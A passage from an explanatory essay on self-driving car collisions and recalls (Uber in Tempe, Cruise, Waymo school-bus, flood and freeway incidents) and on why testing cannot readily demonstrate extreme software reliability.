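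The software also responded badly once it recognised an emergency. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Even within those limits, the car needed only about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. When the software first labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, she was still about 50 metres away. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the collision without unusually hard braking.

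At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the system began "action suppression", a one-second delay in which it held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would not have stopped the car in time, but if the brakes had taken full effect immediately, it would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

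The car did not brake hard after the one-second suppression period either. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking fully to soften the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

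The human operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators. It listed two further factors, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

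Uber changed the software so that it used an object's previous positions even after its label changed. It also removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. It also tested many changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from keeping the tracking history.

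### San Francisco, 2023: a bus that bends

The NTSB had a detailed timeline for the Tempe crash. For two collisions in 2023, the main public sources are the companies' own blog posts and the recall reports they filed with NHTSA. These give less detail about the software, and each company had an interest in presenting its failure as rare.

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections joined by a flexible connection.

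According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front. When the bus then slowed, the software wrongly estimated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

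Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had recognised that the bus could bend. It therefore used a reasonable model for an articulated bus, in which the rear follows the front. The error was to rely on a prediction about the front, which the sensors could no longer detect, when the slowing rear section was visible directly ahead.

The classification was correct, but it may have made the outcome worse. If the software had treated the bus as one rigid object, it would not have made predictions about a hidden front section, and the car would probably have timed its braking by the bus's slowing rear. More detailed labels can therefore cause new failures, because each one comes with assumptions about how the object moves.

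Cruise notes that its cars encountered articulated buses every day, so it was the sequence of events that was rare. The collision depended on the vehicles' positions when the car approached, the car's speed, and the bus slowing within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. An engineer who counted articulated buses in the training data might have found thousands and concluded that the model had little left to learn about them. The previous section's question of what counts as a "kind" therefore applies to movements as well as objects.

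The faulty behaviour came from a software release in January 2023, and Cruise updated its cars two days after the collision. Its recall covered 300 driving systems.

### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, but the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where the front left of the Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

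A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck. This pickup was facing backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the rear. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), those wheels were turned sharply to one side, which held the pickup at a steady angle behind the tow truck. Waymo reported that its software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle in this position would move.

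Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither account includes the label that the software gave the pickup or the path it predicted. The software might have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, or that it would drive off in the direction it was facing. Either prediction would suit most vehicles at an odd angle, because they are usually in the middle of a turn, but this pickup stayed at its angle.

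Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused minor damage but no injuries. Neither car was carrying riders, and the automated system was responsible for monitoring the road. Waymo recalled 444 driving systems, all of which had received new software by January 12, 2024.

The second collision shows how errors can be correlated across a fleet. The two cars ran the same software and met the same pickup in the same position, so their errors were hardly independent. Once one car had hit the pickup, any other Waymo car that came up behind the same tow truck was quite likely to hit it too. Engineers estimating how often new kinds of situation arise should count the two collisions as one encounter, but both count towards the risk to other road users.

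### What a better classifier would have changed

The four records and the Delray Beach case differ in where the process first went wrong.

| Collision | Was the obstacle detected? | Label | Predicted motion | What the car did | Who had to watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | No record of it | None | None | Kept its speed | The driver |
| Delray Beach | Not consistently | Not reported | Not reported | Kept its speed | The driver |
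| Tempe | Yes | Changing and wrong | Mostly standing still or along the next lane | Gave a warning 0.2 seconds before impact | A test operator |
| San Francisco | Yes | Correct | Continuing forward | Braked too late | The automated system |
| Phoenix | Yes | Not reported | Wrong, details not reported | Hit the pickup at low relative speed | The automated system |

The Williston crash happened mainly because the system was not designed to handle crossing traffic, and the same is probably true of Delray Beach. Training the camera system on the sides of trailers might have helped it detect the trucks more reliably, but that alone probably would not have been enough, because emergency braking also needed agreement from a radar meant for vehicles moving in the same direction. Restricting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic would have kept it off both highways without any improvement in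 recognition, although an inattentive driver can still crash while steering the car himself.

In Tempe, the classification and prediction errors were closely connected. A classifier that had continuously labelled the woman a pedestrian might have saved her. The NTSB explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could predict their path from their observed speed if the label stayed the same. Consistently labelling her a bicycle would not have helped, because the software would have kept predicting travel along the left lane. If the software had kept her tracking history, it might have detected that she was crossing, even with the same poor labels.

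A better classifier would not have helped in San Francisco, because the label was already correct. The Phoenix case is harder to judge, because labelling the pickup "towed backwards at an angle" would have helped only if the prediction software also had a suitable model of how such a vehicle moves.

In Tempe and San Francisco, and perhaps in Phoenix, the cars would have predicted better by simply extending the movement their sensors had measured. The woman was walking across the road, the back of the bus was slowing down, and the pickup was being dragged steadily forward. But a car that relied only on measured movement would do worse whenever that movement was about to change, such as when a cyclist looks over her shoulder before turning. A safer design could compare the car's usual prediction with one based only on measured movement and slow down if they disagreed, though it would brake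 more often for hazards that never develop.

Uber's experience after Tempe suggests that this drawback may be smaller than engineers fear. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed action suppression. However, its cars were driving on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, which is weak evidence about busy roads at 45 mph.

These collisions are too few to show how common each type of error is. Classification errors that don't cause a crash are rarely reported publicly, so such errors may be much more common than the records suggest. A car can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping.

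## Do software fixes remove rare failures for good?

Companies usually respond to failures like these by changing the software, and some of the changes seem to have worked. But in 2025 and 2026 Waymo tried to fix how its cars behaved around school buses, floods and freeway construction zones, and each time more incidents followed.

### The repair loop

A repair starts when somebody finds a failure, perhaps in a car's logs or through a police ticket. Engineers search recorded drives for similar cases and build more of them in a simulator. For the pickup in Phoenix, they might vary the angle, the lane and the light. They use these cases to retrain the model or rewrite a rule. Before releasing the new version, they run it on a library of old cases to check that it still handles them, which programmers call regression testing. If it passes, they send it to a few cars, then to the whole fleet,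 and repeat the process when somebody finds another failure.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, documents one cycle of finding and fixing a failure. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a software change. A safety committee decided on October 30 to release it ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17. The process took eight weeks from the first known event to the last update. In that time, Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

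### How a fix can miss variants or cause new errors

Engineers can test a repair only on the variations they have recorded or thought of. If all their pictures of overturned trucks were taken in daylight, the retrained model may still fail on an overturned truck at night.

Retraining can also break something that used to work, because the same weights handle many kinds of input. Suppose the old model gave a stack of hay bales beside the road a logit of 3.1 for "other" and 3.0 for "truck". Engineers add pictures of overturned trucks to the training data, and retraining raises the "truck" logit by 0.2 for any large pale box near the ground. The model now labels the hay a truck, and the car may brake for it. Regression tests catch this error only if they include hay bales.

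Hand-written rules are easier to inspect, but they can conflict. The school-bus failure came from such a conflict, triggered by a software release dated August 20, 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, so the car moved off to get out of the way. According to the filing, the feature had never caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo presumably ran its usual tests on the release, and they did not catch the problem.

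### School buses, before and after the remedy

The November update made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than not blocking it. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

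The incidents continued after Waymo's update. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, at least five of them after the update. The rollout took 12 days, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet. But that can't explain an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, which the NTSB is investigating along with similar ones.

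In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

The fix may have made incidents less frequent even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. With hypothetical counts of 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. The real figures could be better or worse. But the fix did not remove the failure, since incidents continued after it.

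Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This suggests that later changes worked better than the first one, although schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

Cars can also pass a stopped school bus for more than one reason. A letter from NHTSA to Waymo describes the incident that started the agency's original investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle. If so, changing the car's priorities would not have helped, because the car could not detect the signals it should have stopped for. A regulator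 or a parent would count both cases as the same failure, but they need different fixes.

### Floods and construction zones

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in. Rescuers had already pulled another empty Waymo car from high water on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

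Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, and a permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The interim measure did not change how the cars responded to water, so it worked only where Waymo predicted flooding. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

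The freeway failures followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 of them. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to help the cars detect closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. A passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone that month told CBS News that it sped up despite the signs and flashing lights.

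Knowing about planned closures would have helped in Phoenix. It was less useful in the Bay Area, where cars already on the freeway steered through rows of cones. Waymo says the software either missed the construction zone or gave higher priority to avoiding another hazard, but it doesn't say how many of the seven cars each cause accounts for.

This time Waymo took its cars off the freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The fix improved recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made the car slow down whenever the software detected that it *might* be in one, which reduces the danger even if recognition remains imperfect. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

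Koopman, the safety researcher who made the heavy-tail argument, wrote that month in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had now failed with three quick fixes in a row. He argues that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because companies cannot track every hazard in real time. He also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made repairs harder, but gives no evidence that it has. It could have, since engineers can't change one behaviour of a large network by simply editing a line of code.

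### California's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

A year later, the construction-zone problem returned. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department told CBS News that the incidents had happened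 despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May events. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this was the second pause since the service began, after the one in May. The June recall report also mentions the restrictions in April.

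On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-news site AutoSpies, that filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision. Waymo is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

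The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car set off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same collision, and lists a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. A human driver would normally keep waiting for the officer's next signal even if a bus blocked her view. As in Tempe, the software did not properly use something it had already observed. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, six months after the crash.

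Reports disagree on how many vehicles these recalls cover. AutoSpies gives 4,488 vehicles running the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, cites a report that gives 3,871. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars, had the same number, so the figure may have been copied from there. The higher figure is more plausible, but it comes from a secondhand account of the filings.

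### Failures to recognise and failures to act

Better recognition would have prevented only some of these incidents.

| Problem | Did the software recognise it? | What the car did | After the first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Yes, in the cases behind the recall | Stopped or slowed, then moved off too early | More incidents |
| Flooded roads | Yes | Slowed down but did not stop | More incidents |
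| Construction zones, Phoenix | No | Drove past ramp-closure signs | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Not always | Drove between cones into closed lanes | More incidents in the autumn |
| Officers directing traffic | Yes, at first | Set off after losing sight of the officer | Too recent to tell |

The school-bus case suggests that a failure to act on correct information is no easier to repair than a failure to recognize an object, even though engineers can change a priority without collecting thousands of new pictures. A car that should never block a bus, never pass one with its lights flashing and always make way for an ambulance needs an order of priority for every combination of these duties, and engineers can overlook rare combinations as easily as rare objects.

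### Why later fixes achieve less

Software had many kinds of rare failure well before machine learning became common. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in nine of the company's large software products, estimating how often each fault would cause a failure on a typical customer's machine. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure at most once in 5,000 years of use. Only about 2 percent would do so more than once in 50 years, but these caused most of the failures that customers experienced.

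Fixing one fault that appears every 50 years prevents as many failures as fixing 100 that each appear every 5,000 years. Engineers find the frequent faults first because those cause the most trouble. After that, each repair takes about as much effort as before but prevents far fewer failures.

Once the remaining faults are rare enough, repairs can do more harm than good. Suppose one update in 20 introduces a new fault that causes one failure per million miles. Each update then adds an average of 0.05 failures per million miles. The update is still well worth making if it removes a fault that causes one failure per million miles. If the fault causes only one failure per 100 million miles, or 0.01 per million, the update makes the car less reliable on average, at least until somebody finds and fixes the new fault. Better regression testing and putting several repairs into one release both reduce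 the added risk per repair.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, called this slowdown a "march of nines" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. Each further nine takes about as much work as the one before but prevents fewer failures. If a car fails on 100 of every 1,000 trips, reaching the second nine prevents 90 of those failures, the third prevents 9 more, and the fourth prevents 0.9.

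This is a rule of thumb from experience. Karpathy does not say whether he means nines per trip, per mile or per decision. He is also unsure whether his team gained two or three nines in his five years with it. At that rate each nine takes about two years, so three more would take about six years.

His rule is more optimistic than the power-law calculation, in which each additional nine takes a hundred times as much data when b = 2. Both can hold if collecting data keeps getting easier. A company whose fleet and automatic filters grow quickly enough could gather a hundred times as many useful examples with the same number of engineers. If the fleet stopped growing, each nine would probably start to take longer.

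### What recalls leave out

One advantage of software fixes is that they can reach a whole fleet. A human driver who has a near miss in a construction zone teaches nobody else, while Waymo's June update reached all its driverless cars within two weeks. Each repair is made only once, and new cars start with all the earlier ones. But updates can spread new faults the same way, as when the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus failure to more than 3,000 cars.

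The other reply is that successful repairs attract little attention because nothing happens afterwards. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers that the software sometimes failed to detect. Waymo updated every affected car by the end of December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. It filed the recall the following May because US law requires one even for a safety defect that the company has already fixed. The later recalls over buses, floods, freeways and hand signals concern other problems. The lack of a repeat recall is consistent with a lasting repair, both here and for the towed pickup and the articulated bus, though a few minor recurrences might not lead to another recall.

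Nobody can work out the share of successful repairs from recalls and headlines. If Waymo made 200 repairs in a year and 190 of them held, most of the news would be about the other ten. Koopman points out that some quick fixes may also have failed without leading to a news story or a recall. For the public to know how often repairs work, a company would have to publish how often each kind of failure occurred per million miles before and after its repair, including the kinds that never made the news.

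## Can testing show that a system is reliable enough?

Even if companies published failure rates per million miles, the figures would mean little unless they were based on enough miles, and measuring rare failures requires an enormous number of miles.

Testing can prove that a system never fails only if it covers every possible input. Engineers can do that for a circuit with 20 on-off switches, which has about a million settings, but there are far too many possible camera pictures to test. When a test covers only some inputs, a model with a small error rate can get a perfect score by luck, so a perfect score can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

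### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the upper limit, statisticians look for the p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

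p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would produce a failure. The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what we knew about the system before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

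If a system classifies 10,000 test images without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.03 percent, or one error in 3,333 images. At 30 images a second, that still allows 32 errors an hour. Showing 99.9999 percent accuracy per image would take 3 million images without an error. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of images tested, so the team would need nearly 60 percent more images to support the same claim.

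### How many miles a car would need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

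The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a safe car could easily fail the test. Cars as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Even cars ten times safer would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars would need to drive if some deaths occurred during the test.

| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
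|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles figure comes from the random variation in the number of deaths. If x deaths occur, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. The margin falls to 20 percent at 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. The last row assumes that the cars really are 20 percent safer and gives the test an 80 percent chance of showing it. If they were only 5 percent safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

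Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo's recall of June 2026 covered 3,871 cars. If 4,000 cars drove as continuously as Kalra and Paddock assumed, they would cover 275 million miles in under four months and 8.8 billion in ten years. So a company can now collect enough miles for the easiest of these tests, but it collects them in ordinary traffic, after putting the cars into service. A larger fleet therefore does not answer Kalra and Paddock's main objection, which was to proving safety by test-driving before release.

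### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a much stricter target in aviation. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, excluding software faults. Even at that rate, one critical system installed on 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

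The limit for airliners is one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on ten thousand machines. The death rate for human driving on US roads is far easier to test against because it is roughly 270 times higher, at about one death in 3.7 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 mph.

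In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A machine that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They examined several shortcuts and found that none avoided the long test.

One way to shorten testing is to extrapolate from how much repairs improve a program. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trends fitted to six such programs continued, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

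Running the software faster than real time helps only if the software is normally idle most of the time. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip. A company could partly get around this for a camera model by running recorded images on thousands of computers at once, but it would still need billions of hours of new recordings and someone to check the model's answers.

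Engineers might also run several separately written programs and use the majority output. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if they share a weakness and fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The engineers could easily conclude wrongly that the failures were independent.

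Littlewood and Strigini came to the same view using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion. Anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then claims it will run for a million without failing must in effect have believed that before the test.

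Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found little. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92 percent. Bridge builders can justify more confidence because physical structures usually behave continuously. An engineer who loads a beam with twice the expected weight also learns something about every lighter load. Software often lacks this property, so a classifier that is right about a truck at noon and at dusk may still be wrong about it in between.

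Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because many copies had been in use, and they could not have learned it from testing before installation. The calculations of test time do not depend on how the software works inside, so they apply equally to a neural network. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters also recognise the difficulty of showing extreme reliability this way.

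### Machine learning and safety-critical practice

George Pappas chaired the National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems. He said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while "in safety-critical systems, we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The gap between the two error rates is real, but dividing one by the other doesn't measure its size. The ratio is at least 30 million. However, a benchmark score counts errors per picture while the aviation target counts failures per hour, and most mislabelled pictures don't cause a failure.

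Some of the gap comes from what each field measures. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, says that machine-learning researchers usually look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian detector in a car driving at 30 km/h. The usual metrics count missing someone 500 metres away as heavily as missing someone directly in front of the car. An average score can therefore make a detector look more dangerous than it is, or hide the few errors that matter.

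Pappas adds that safety engineers restrict where a system operates until it can meet its target, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. Dietterich also criticises the common practice of training on data that a business collected for other reasons. He wants developers to gather data that cover the conditions in which the system will be used, and to have a process for noticing new kinds of input, retraining the model and validating it again.

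### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three requires independent trials, test conditions that match those in use, and a system that stays the same. Road testing does not fully meet any of these requirements.

A long test record can be almost useless as evidence when conditions change, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies describe a drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily won. Even a thousand perfect laps of the old track would have been poor evidence about performance on the new one. For cars, the human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

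A test is effectively smaller when its trials depend on each other. If the 10,000 pictures are frames from 100 short videos, and the model gets either all or none of each video's frames right, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Willers and colleagues point out that repeated recordings in the same places cause a similar problem.

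They also warn against reusing a test set. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each of which misclassifies 3 pictures in 10,000 on average, and tests them all on the same 10,000 pictures. Each model has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one model gets a perfect score. The team would probably choose that model, even though it is no better than the other 19.

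Software updates cause the most trouble for cars. The fleet of 4,000 cars in the earlier example drives about 100 million miles in six weeks. If the company updated its software every six weeks and counted only the miles driven on the current version, then even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict, since most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, but it is hard to say how much those miles should count. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, so a safety engineer can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time. For example, earlier miles gave no warning that Waymo's August 2025 release would cause cars to drive past stopped school buses.

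Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, called Kalra and Paddock's paper "dated". His reasons included frequent updates, changing surroundings and the difficulty of choosing a human benchmark. Human crash rates vary with many factors, and a company has an incentive to pick a flattering comparison, such as comparing its cars' record on easy roads with an average that includes dangerous ones. Ladkin (2025) replied in the same thread that he saw nothing dated about the questions or the calculations, which agree with the two papers of 1993. The two positions are compatible, because Koopman's objections don't dispute the arithmetic and mostly imply that even the paper's large estimates of the testing required are too low.

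### Getting by with fewer miles

A company can shorten the test if it accepts some further assumption, and the result is then only as good as that assumption.

The simplest way is to count less severe events. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to show a crash rate no higher than the human one. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, we have to assume that the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for automated cars as for human drivers, and it may not be. A car that brakes early in heavy traffic could have very few minor collisions and still fail to detect a trailer across a fast road. In most of the incidents involving Uber's test vehicles before the Tempe crash, other vehicles hit them, and those incidents could reveal little about how the software would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle.

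People also fail to report many crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true human rate is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. If a company counted every crash its cars had and compared their crash rate with the reported human rate, the cars would look about twice as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate to compensate. The correction depends on knowing how common those situations really are. Suppose a team makes pedestrians step out from behind parked cars 1,000 times as often as it thinks they do, and counts each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. If pedestrians actually step out five times as often as the team thinks, its estimate of the rate of these failures will be five times too low.

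In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported a faster method called dense reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic to choose dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these would test the car most. They deleted the uneventful states from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the networks learned only from events that mattered. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives the example of another driver running a red light. The researchers then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks among simulated vehicles.

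They reported that this made the evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. If the same factor applied to Kalra and Paddock's minimum, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. With a 100,000-fold speedup, 342,000 years would become about 3.4 years.

The method saves the time that a car spends in uneventful traffic, but dividing the numbers this way is too simple. The simulated drivers can do only what their model allows, and that model is built from recordings. A pickup that a truck is towing backwards at an angle will not appear in the simulation unless somebody adds it. If the car's software receives the simulated vehicles as positions and speeds instead of camera images, the test covers the car's decisions but not how well it recognizes other vehicles.

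### Safety cases and unknown hazards

Since no single test is enough, safety engineers assemble several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council insists on explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

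For the camera model, the main claim might be that a car driving below 50 km/h in one city by day will hit pedestrians less often than human drivers there do. One supporting claim would be that the test pictures represent those streets. Willers and colleagues suggest listing the weather, road types and objects that matter, checking that each appears in the data as often as it should, and then searching the raw data for gaps the list missed. Other claims would cover the quality of the labels, the braking distance, and what the car does when the model is unsure. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is harder with a reliability figure of 99.9 percent alone.

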